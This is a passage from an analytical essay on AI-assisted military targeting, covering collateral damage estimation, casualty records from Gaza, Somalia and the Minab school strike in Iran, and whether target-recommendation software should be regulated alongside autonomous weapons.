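Comparing Gaza in 2014 with Gaza in 2023 can't separate the software's effect from everything else that changed. A better comparison would follow two similar divisions in the same war, one of which received the software earlier. Suppose each strikes 50 targets a day. The first gets the software and rises to 90. Over the same weeks, headquarters relaxes the rules for everyone, and the second rises to 70 without the software. A before-and-after comparison of the first division would credit the software with 40 extra strikes a day. Subtracting the second division's increase of 20, which came with the new rules, gives a better estimate of 20. This works only if the two divisions' strike counts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so they would need similar terrain, enemies, aircraft and ammunition. Assigning the software at random would make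 that much more likely.

Armies introduce such systems in stages, so they may already have data of this kind. An outage would offer another test. If a unit lost the software for three days and its strikes held steady, either it already had enough targets stored or something other than the software was setting the pace.

The researchers would need to count each target once and record whether it came from an old list, a software proposal, an analyst's own work or troops under fire. The date staff opened each file would be especially useful for Iran. If most of the 13,000 files predate Maven, the software mainly sorted and assigned known targets. The researchers would also need to record refusals, because software could double the number of proposals without increasing the number approved, which would create more work but no more strikes.

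A comparison between a division that uses targeting software and one that doesn't should count bombs as well as targets. Some of Lavender's defenders believe that commanders without enough approved targets would have flattened whole districts. If so, the division with the software might record more targets but drop no more bombs than the other. If it recorded more targets and also dropped more bombs, that would support Ben Daniel's view that the software made a larger bombardment possible.

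## Collateral damage estimates and limits on civilian deaths

Before a planned strike, military staff forecast how many civilians it will kill. This forecast is part of a collateral damage estimate, and the result can determine how senior an officer must approve the attack. Software suits this work well because an estimate combines maps, weapons data and figures on where people live.

### The American method

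The fullest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced. Staff work through these steps and can stop as soon as no civilian building or gathering place lies within the danger radius:

1. They confirm that someone has positively identified the target, outline it on an image and mark every home, school or other civilian object nearby. The radius at this stage is wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.
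2. They choose a weapon and draw a smaller radius. Beyond it, a person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.
3. If civilian buildings are still inside, they change the fuze. A bomb that explodes underground or inside the target throws fewer fragments outward, so staff can use a radius based on blast damage to nearby buildings. They can also move the aim point.
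4. If that isn't enough, they estimate how many civilians the strike will kill or injure by day, by night and during events such as religious holidays.
5. They compare the forecast with the casualty threshold, the number that a given level of command may accept. If the forecast is too high only at night, they restrict the attack to daytime. If it is too high at every hour, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it.

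In dynamic targeting, an aircrew or ground observer may have to make a quick verbal estimate instead, which the instruction calls a "degraded mode" with more risk.

Even the full method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, bombs that malfunction, and ammunition that blows up inside the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn staff never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". A bigger problem, according to a footnote, is that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". Staff base the estimate on the target file, so it can't correct errors in that file. If the file describes a school as part of a naval base, as at Minab, staff may leave the pupils out of the estimate. The 2015 rules required analysts to warn the commander if their imagery was more than 90 days old, but whether that rule still applied in 2026 isn't public.

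### One apartment block

In this hypothetical example, a weapons workshop stands beside a five-story apartment block measuring 80 by 50 feet. The block has 20,000 square feet of floor space, and the radius of the chosen bomb covers 40 percent of it, or 8,000 square feet. The formula is:

expected casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. In this example, the factor is 1. If the population table lists 1.5 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 4 at night, the forecast is 12 casualties by day and 32 at night. With a threshold of 15 casualties, the commander could approve the strike only for daytime.

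Suppose staff move the aim point so that only the outer half of the radius touches the block and covers 20 percent of it. The night forecast falls from 32 to 4. Much of the reduction is real, because the bomb explodes farther away. But some of it occurs because a factor in the estimate drops by three-quarters at a line on the map, even though the danger changes gradually there.

The occupancy figure matters just as much. With the original aim point, the forecasts are:

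| Who is in the block | Day forecast | Night forecast | When a threshold of 15 allows the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of residents have left | 3 | 7 | Day or night |
| Half have left | 6 | 16 | Day only |
| Everyone has stayed | 12 | 32 | Day only |
| Displaced relatives have doubled the number | 24 | 64 | Never |

The bomb and the building are the same in every row. The published instruction leaves the population table blank for each command to fill in, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the population figures, which affect the result most.

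### Counting phones in Gaza

A fixed table of this kind is of little use when most of a city's residents are fleeing. The Israeli military used phone data to estimate how many people remained, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) in The New York Times. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, 17 of whom described the model.

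On November 16, 2023, Israel struck the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. The neighborhood was largely empty by the time of the strike, so the model would have predicted only a few people inside, or three if, for example, 20 percent of the phones in the sector were still active. But dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people in the house, at least 42 of whom died. The military said it was attacking a tunnel.

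A correct district average can still give the wrong number of people for a particular house. For example, if a sector had 100 houses with 16 residents each and 80 percent of the residents left, 320 people would remain, and the model would assign about three to each house. But if those who stayed gathered in six houses for company or shelter, those houses would hold about 53 people each and the other 94 would be empty. Three officers told the Times that the model did not account for this tendency to cluster.

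The error grows when an army attacks people at home. Once an alert reports that a man has entered a house, that house can't be one of the 94 empty ones, so the best forecast is now 53. An officer who still uses the sector's average ignores the most useful fact available, that somebody lives there.

Phone data was also an unreliable measure of how many people were present. Many people had no power to charge their phones, networks failed, and a phone near a sector's border could register in the wrong sector. Reception failed across Gaza several hours before the Malaka strike. Eight officers described cases in which hours passed between an estimate and the attack. In one case, officers had last checked a money changer's location seven hours before the strike, which killed two women after he had left.

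Officers sometimes used more careful methods, hacking a target's phone to hear who was nearby or tracing the phones of a building's prewar residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked time to do this for junior militants. Starting in November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were badly wrong. Israeli air force analysts also asked for more drone surveillance, with little effect for at least several weeks. In its reply to the Times, the military did not address questions about the model.

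### Israel's limits after October 7

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine gave a similar limit for junior militants and a limit of over 100 for a senior commander. Four officers told The New York Times that senior generals or politicians had occasionally approved strikes endangering more than 100 people to kill a Hamas leader.

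The order also made warning shots on roofs optional, and officers said crews then rarely used them. Warnings affect the forecast of civilian deaths because they change who is inside. In 2014, the Israeli military phoned neighbors and fired a warning projectile before bombing the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar, which shows why commanders wanted to do without warnings. On October 10, 2023, the military gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting. According to his brother, the strike killed him and 20 relatives.

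A high limit can also affect the choice of weapon. If a one-ton bomb is forecast to kill 18 civilians, a limit of five forces staff to look for a smaller bomb or a different time to strike. A limit of 20 does not, though the law still requires them to take feasible precautions. Two senior Israeli officials said the air force had used one-ton bombs on whole office towers even when a smaller munition could have killed the target. The military said the rules of war always governed its choice of munitions.

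The Israeli military later tightened the limits. From November 5, 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. But mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer, a limit Kingsley describes as far above the prewar norm.

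The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after October 7 but said it had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict "unprecedented", citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants' efforts to hide among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza. These are reasons to accept more risk to reach an important target, but they are less convincing as reasons to apply the same limit to a commander and a lookout, whose deaths bring very different military advantages.

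### What the witnesses in *NAZA* add

Israeli staff also used the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage as a unit of measurement. The National's *Naza review* (2026) explains that they described a bombing that killed 15 civilians as "15 Naza" and never used words such as "women and children". One witness says in the film, "Twenty Naza became a benchmark". His figure matches the maximum set by the October 7 order. Most strikes can still fall far below a maximum, but the word "benchmark" suggests that officers came to see 20 deaths as normal for a strike.

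The film also suggests that better forecasts would not have stopped some strikes. The directors write in +972 Magazine that one officer knew of hundreds of cases in which families were at home. He could hear a television, a prayer or a crying baby, and he cleared the strikes anyway. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." In such cases the army had far better information than a count of phones in the district. Correcting the model would have raised the forecast for a house like the Malakas', but it would not have stopped a strike if the forecast stayed within the limit.

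The directors conclude that the killing was intentional. A forecast shows that officers expected civilians to die, but this is true of any army that makes forecasts, including those that use them to spare civilians. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as the orders, the value of the targets and statements like this officer's.

The film's disputed figure is 500 expected deaths in one strike. The Times reported an order of October 8, 2023 that set the same number as the limit for all strikes in Gaza in one day. Nothing shows that the witness confused the two, but the coincidence is a reason for extra caution.

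### American limits and the civilian-harm program

The United States has at times set a higher threshold than Israel's 20. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. A threshold therefore determines who makes the decision, and may not prevent any strikes. The two limits are hard to compare because Israeli officers could apply theirs to strikes on tens of thousands of junior militants in their homes.

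The US military removed the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that such a number is a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which civilian casualties are acceptable. The argument against a cutoff is that it can block a strike whose military value justifies a higher risk. General Lloyd Austin was known for giving field commanders flexibility when the cutoff constrained them. Without a cutoff, commanders can judge each strike individually, but a forecast of 25 civilian casualties no longer automatically requires a superior's decision.

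In 2022, the Pentagon introduced a broader strategy for reducing civilian harm. It called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack, and led to a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In the ProPublica article *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025, months before the war with Iran. The administration also lowered the level of command that could authorize lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

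Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of these sources helped build the program, and their claim can't be checked against results because it ended before it was fully in place. The claim is most plausible for a case like Minab, because a current map of civilian sites addresses the exact error in that file. A stricter casualty limit would not have affected a strike whose forecast civilian casualties were near zero.

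### Limits per strike and total deaths

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total, because the number of strikes can keep growing. If officers may risk 15 civilian deaths in each strike, the rule permits up to 15,000 deaths over 1,000 strikes. The law doesn't set an overall limit either, because officers judge proportionality one attack at a time.

Targeting software can increase the number of strikes, so the total number of civilians an army may put at risk can rise even when the limit per strike falls. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a day and may risk up to 20 civilian lives in each, or 2,000 a day. If new software helps it carry out 300 strikes a day and commanders cut the limit to ten, the permitted daily total rises to 3,000.

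These totals are what the rule allows, and actual deaths could be lower or higher. If forecasts average two civilian deaths per strike and are accurate, 1,000 strikes would kill about 2,000 civilians. But the limit applies to the forecast. If a faulty model predicts two deaths per strike and ten civilians die in each, the same strikes would kill 10,000, and every strike would still be recorded as within the limit.

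Israel's order of October 8 allowed all strikes on Gaza together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. The army hit an average of 537 targets a day in the first five days of the war. At one strike per target, the daily cap allowed an average of less than one endangered civilian per strike, while the limit of 20 per strike would have allowed almost 11,000 a day. The leadership removed the daily cap after two days, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

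Military officials described the daily cap as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. A commander could reduce that danger by requiring a superior to review the campaign whenever total forecast deaths reach a threshold not disclosed to individual units. The review would also need a count of the people earlier strikes had actually killed, but 11 officers involved in choosing targets said the Israeli military rarely tried to make one.

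## Casualty records, strike investigations and the claim of less civilian harm

Armies that use targeting software seldom publish full counts of the civilians they kill. Most figures come from monitoring groups, health ministries, journalists and United Nations investigators. Many makers and users of the software claim that it reduces civilian harm, and these records are the best way for outsiders to check that claim.

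### How software could save lives

Tired analysts work from old files and miss things in plain view, and software might help them. It could mark people the crew has overlooked in drone video. It could compare a target file with other sources and flag contradictions, or detect that a building has changed since anyone last looked at it. It could also find the smallest weapon that would destroy the target, and the hour when the fewest people are nearby.

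Checking for outdated files has the clearest potential to reduce civilian harm. Suppose an army plans to hit 1,000 buildings on the first day of a war. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new satellite images of one building, the list takes 500 hours. If software compares all the images and flags 50 buildings that have changed, analysts can examine those in 25 hours. Without the software, an army in a hurry might skip the comparison.

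Palantir now argues publicly that its technology reduces civilian harm. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply contains no casualty figures. The Israeli military also says its tools reduce harm to civilians.

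Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, he writes, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison fails in one important way, because car companies can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers, while no armed force publishes equivalent figures for strikes.

The best numerical support for the claim that AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian harm is the XVIII Airborne Corps's 2021 test, in which software made analysts more precise at identifying objects in images. The test did not measure harm to people.

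### Number of strikes and harm per strike

Total civilian deaths in a campaign can rise even as the average number killed per strike falls, if the number of strikes grows enough. If 15 percent of an army's targets are mistakes, 100 strikes include 15 mistaken ones. If software cuts that share to 5 percent but lets the army carry out 300 strikes, there are still 15 mistaken strikes, and at 400 strikes there are 20.

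Supporters usually judge AI-assisted targeting by the average civilian harm per strike and critics by the total. Both can be right about the same war, because more strikes can raise the total even if the average falls. Albergotti himself warns that, in the worst case, more strikes could mean deadly errors on a large scale.

Fewer mistakes do not always mean less harm per strike. A program can correctly report that a militant has come home and still lead to a strike on a house with his family inside.

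### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results, from which the last column and the deaths per strike follow:

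| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect greater harm per strike. To keep the total at 25 while striking 153 times, US forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 percent.

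The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces striking there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without Maven.

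The rules also changed during Shabibi's "before" period, so it mixes strict and loose rules. It would be fairer to count only the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival as "before", though that would leave even fewer strikes to compare.

The numbers of harmful strikes are small, about nine of 64 (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true share of harmful strikes had not changed, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in four. The increase in that share could therefore be due to chance, although the increase in the total number of strikes is much too large to explain that way.

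It is also unclear how much officers used the software. Katrina Manson, whose book is the source for the arrival date, reports that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using Maven's first algorithms. If she is right, many strikes in the "after" period may have been made without Maven. That would weaken the case against the software, but the period also wouldn't show what a better version could do.

Civilian deaths are hard to count in Somalia too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions in the campaign since 2007. The minimum of 104 deaths in the four years Shabibi compares is higher than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign. Perhaps his comparison includes strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States less confidently, or Airwars has since revised its records. Much of the information from before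 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the way researchers gathered reports may also have changed.

Other countries also bomb Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, which Hiiraan Online republished, explains that broad criteria help monitors hold the United States to account, especially since it has a history of passing off covert strikes as someone else's. But these criteria can also lead monitors to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, and readers who ignore this may misjudge a trend. The warning applies to Shabibi's comparison, which is about a trend.

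Official casualty figures are also unreliable. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade, a woman and a child who died in a strike near El Buur on April 1, 2018. Airwars estimated that the true number of deaths could be as much as 6,800 percent higher, or about 138. The Intercept (2019) suggested, based on a command document and remarks by a former special operations commander, that the command may have classed every military-aged male it killed as a combatant. If so, its figures can't show whether targeting software reduces harm to civilian men.

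DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) that in 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so there has been even less to compare since then.

Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. The headline of his Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is literally true, but many readers will take it to mean that the AI caused the deaths, which the records can't establish.

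### Casualty lists from Gaza

Gaza has a much more detailed record of deaths. Its Health Ministry publishes lists with each person's name, age, sex and identity number. The lists do not separate fighters from civilians, and they leave out many people whose bodies are still under rubble.

Dividing deaths by targets gives a crude measure of harm per strike. By November 10, 2023, the ministry had counted about 11,000 dead and Israel had reported hitting 15,000 targets, which works out to roughly 0.7 deaths per target. In the 2014 war, before the army had Gospel or Lavender, the United Nations counted about 2,250 Palestinian dead. Israel hit between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in that war, so the ratio was around 0.4.

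These figures include fighters and people killed by shelling and ground troops, so the comparison is rough. It does not support the idea that the newer tools reduced harm, but the rules had also changed, as in Somalia. Israel had raised the number of civilians officers were allowed to endanger and had largely stopped warning residents. A tool that made strikes more precise could have saved some lives without offsetting the harm from those decisions.

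In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a leaked Israeli intelligence database of more than 47,000 people whom the army considered members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The outlets calculated that named fighters made up 17 percent of the dead and concluded that the other 83 percent were civilians. The Israeli military called the figures incorrect, and HonestReporting also disputed them.

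The weak step in this calculation is treating everyone outside the database as a civilian. Intelligence staff could record a fighter's death only if they knew his name and had learned that he was dead. Fighters who died in tunnels or under collapsed buildings may have remained listed as alive, and some armed men were never on the list. If the army's public claim of about 20,000 dead fighters had been right, 62 percent of the dead would not have been fighters.

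The database may also contain errors in the opposite direction. Like Lavender's list, it has more names than would be expected from prewar estimates of the number of fighters. If the staff who compiled it used a similarly loose definition of membership, some of the 8,900 were not fighters.

The database is still important evidence, because it is the army's own record and its total is less than half the number of dead fighters the army claimed publicly. But it can't show what the software did, because it covers deaths from every kind of weapon and nobody has published which of the dead Lavender had marked or which buildings Gospel had proposed. To connect the deaths to the software, a researcher would need to match the names in both systems with the strike files.

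### The Minab school, from the first fence to the strike

Investigators know much more about one American strike, which hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. The mistake behind it had developed over about ten years.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the compound and it had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Construction ended in 2017, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Torpey summarizes for Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Torpey also mentions a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

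In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the entry. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, the central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

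The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Someone who compared them with older images, or who looked closely without trusting the label, might have recognized a school.

CNN reported that the military's target-development system contained warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war. Staff then loaded the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Bloomberg reported that the pace of the opening attack left less time for further checks. None of the remaining specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

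It is also unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, Maven's former head, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said he could hardly find staff for it as early as 2017.

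### The number of dead

There is no final casualty count. Shalev (2026) gives two of the most detailed counts in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The Associated Press, in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and CNN, in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, differ on what Iranian state media announced. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives an early press figure.

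| Deaths | Who counted | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev |
| 157, including 123 children | Independent investigators | Shalev |
| 168, most of them children | Iranian state media | Naharnet |
| At least 175 | Press reports, March 2026 | Gizmodo |
| 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | Cohen |

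The highest figure probably arose because someone mistook the total of 168 for the number of children and added the adults to it. The prosecutor's count is the easiest to check because it is divided into groups, although the groups Shalev lists add up to 155. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The true number is therefore probably close to 156, and press figures range from there to 182.

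### Human error, software or both

Officials' first explanation, given to The New York Times (2026) on March 11, was that the error probably reflected a common human mistake and was unlikely to be the result of new technology. Two sources confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike and an intelligence error.

A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled target lists over decades. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen long in advance, whereas AI was then mostly used to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally have looked at the list again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd about the site, they could have checked it with image-comparison software, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

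Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is the most convincing case for the claim that AI reduces civilian harm, because the missing information was public and a computer could have searched for it.

Bloomberg reported on September 18 that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, according to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Some users expected the system to flag outdated records and contradictions, though it was unclear why. Work on target lists that used to take hours now took minutes. The officials described this overreliance as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and old satellite images.

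Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check Albergotti had in mind was technically feasible, and that Maven did not perform it, at least not in this form, when the missiles were launched.

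The two accounts are compatible. People created the false entry and failed to correct it. Maven then moved it quickly to the top of a list, and some users wrongly assumed the system would have caught the error. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation than Albergotti's and had six more months of findings. But officials have reasons to share blame with a supplier, and Palantir has reasons to refuse it. Only the review itself could show how large a role the investigators attributed to Maven.

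CNN's report bears most directly on the claim that software can prevent such errors. If its sources are right, the military already had an automatic warning about old intelligence, and commanders went ahead anyway. A better detector of outdated files would then have given them another warning that they could also have ignored. Officials told Bloomberg that users had expected Maven to warn them, which seems to conflict with CNN's account. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the older target-development system and did not follow the file into Maven, so the two groups of officers saw different screens, but neither report settles this.

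There may also be fewer separate reports of the analyst's note than it seems. Bloomberg reported the note in June, and the Los Angeles Times article is probably the same article, because The Decoder's summary of it quotes a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave to Bloomberg. One of CNN's sources separately mentioned a surveillance tool that had picked up the changes, which gives the story some independent support.

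### What the official inquiries have released

The Pentagon has published none of its findings. According to Cohen's CNN report, staff finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible. Leaders never ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. The investigation's findings reached Central Command in April, and the command was still holding them in July. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, conceded on May 19 only that the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

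In September, the UN mission reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US strikes on the school in Minab and on a sports facility in the city of Lamerd were war crimes (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, Reuters). The Lamerd strike killed 22 people, and Central Command denies carrying it out. The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target in Minab, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". It accused the United States of acting recklessly despite knowing that there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

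"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission worked without American cooperation. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission's conclusion does not depend on whether a person or a computer put the school on the list, because attackers have to verify a target in either case.

### A truck in Barisha

An older case shows how a correct detection can lead to civilian harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a farm laborer called Barakat was riding home with two friends from work at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat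 and his friends. Barakat lost his right arm, and both friends died.

The military rejected Barakat's claim that he and his friends were civilians harmed by mistake, and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven worked as intended by detecting a real vehicle, but the commander misjudged the people inside. Without the software, they might have gone unnoticed.

### Evidence that would test the claim

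Cases like Minab and Barisha show how an error can pass through Maven and how a detection can lead to a wrongful attack, but not how often either happens. They are also a biased sample, because relatives and reporters investigate strikes that kill children, while a strike that an officer cancels after software spots children leaves outsiders nothing to investigate. Armed forces could correct this bias by publishing records of cancelled strikes, with the reason for each, after enough time has passed to protect their methods.

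Linking a strike's outcome to software requires a record of whether AI found, ranked or checked the target. Such information is very rare. In early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first public statement of its kind about individual strikes. Local reports said the strikes killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty. One set of strikes is far too few to compare civilian harm with and without AI.

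Testing whether software reduces civilian harm would require a large sample. If 20 percent of strikes harmed civilians without the software and 15 percent did with it, a study would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Airwars counts only 302 declared US actions in Somalia since 2007. There were more than enough strikes in Iran, but Hudson writes in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of them, which leaves no comparison group. He also points out that no rule requires an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

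A few strikes can also dominate any average. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an August 2026 Pentagon report to Congress that acknowledged more than 140 civilian deaths in two attacks in Yemen. Researchers should therefore compare the share of strikes that harm civilians as well as the number of deaths per strike. The Yemen report also shows that the Pentagon can investigate and disclose such deaths when the law requires it to.

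Replaying old target files would give an answer sooner and put nobody at risk. Auditors could take 1,000 past files, including 20 that investigations have shown to be wrong, hide the outcomes, and give the files both to the new checking software and to analysts working without it. If the software flagged 15 of the 20 bad files and 40 good ones, staff would have to review 55 files to prevent 15 mistaken strikes, a workload most commanders could manage. If it flagged 600 good files instead of 40, officers would soon learn to dismiss its warnings. The auditors should also record what officers do after each flag, because CNN's sources say that commanders had warnings about their intelligence before Minab and approved the strikes anyway.

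## Whether decision-support systems should be regulated with autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years. Software that only proposes targets falls outside those talks because a person makes the decision. Critics think this is too lenient on armies when the person barely checks the proposed target. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender is a data-processing system, not an autonomous weapon, but argues that its use involves the same loss of meaningful human control.

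A hypothetical case helps to test the proposals. Software scores everyone in a city and lists 1,000 men as suspected militants. One officer approves the whole list in an hour, an average of 3.6 seconds a name, and piloted aircraft attack the men over the following weeks. If 90 percent of the identifications are correct, 100 of the men are not militants.

### The argument for joint rules

The case for regulating both kinds of system together has three steps:

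1. Autonomous weapons are objectionable because no human really decides whom or what they attack.
2. Where review is nominal, no human really decides on a recommended target either.
3. The same limits should therefore apply to both.

The claim about autonomous weapons is too broad. Warships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles because no sailor could react in time, and few people object to them. The objection is much stronger when the targets are people, or objects with people nearby. Critics also have worries unrelated to human decisions, such as weapons that behave unpredictably. The narrower objection about human targets still fits a list of 1,000 men well.

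Nominal review resembles the use of an autonomous weapon more closely than it may seem, because anyone who launches such a weapon also makes some decisions, such as where it will search and for what. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's group of governmental experts, specifies that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets. The officer in the example similarly made one general decision, to trust the list, but no real decision about any man on it.

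But if the same officer spent an hour on one man's file, listened to his calls and was free to refuse, a human would have made the decision, even though the software was the same. Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second checks show that nominal review happens, but they don't show how common it is. The argument therefore supports limits on how the software is used more than limits on the software itself.

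An objection that applies to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems does not always call for the same remedy. Several measures in the December draft, such as a self-destruct mechanism or a defined perimeter, are meant for a machine already on its way. They would do little for a list of names, which staff can recheck or delete until the aircraft attack. Other measures, including realistic testing, training and steps against automation bias, would transfer easily to decision-support systems. The draft also suggests limiting the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. A similar cap of 20 names per approval would force the officer to give 50 approvals, though all 50 could still come within the hour.

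The best argument for regulating decision-support systems together with autonomous weapons is that regulating them separately invites evasion. If a treaty restricted autonomous weapons but not systems with nominal human review, an army could avoid the restrictions by having someone approve a target every few seconds, and still keep much of the speed.

### Refusal, maps and databases

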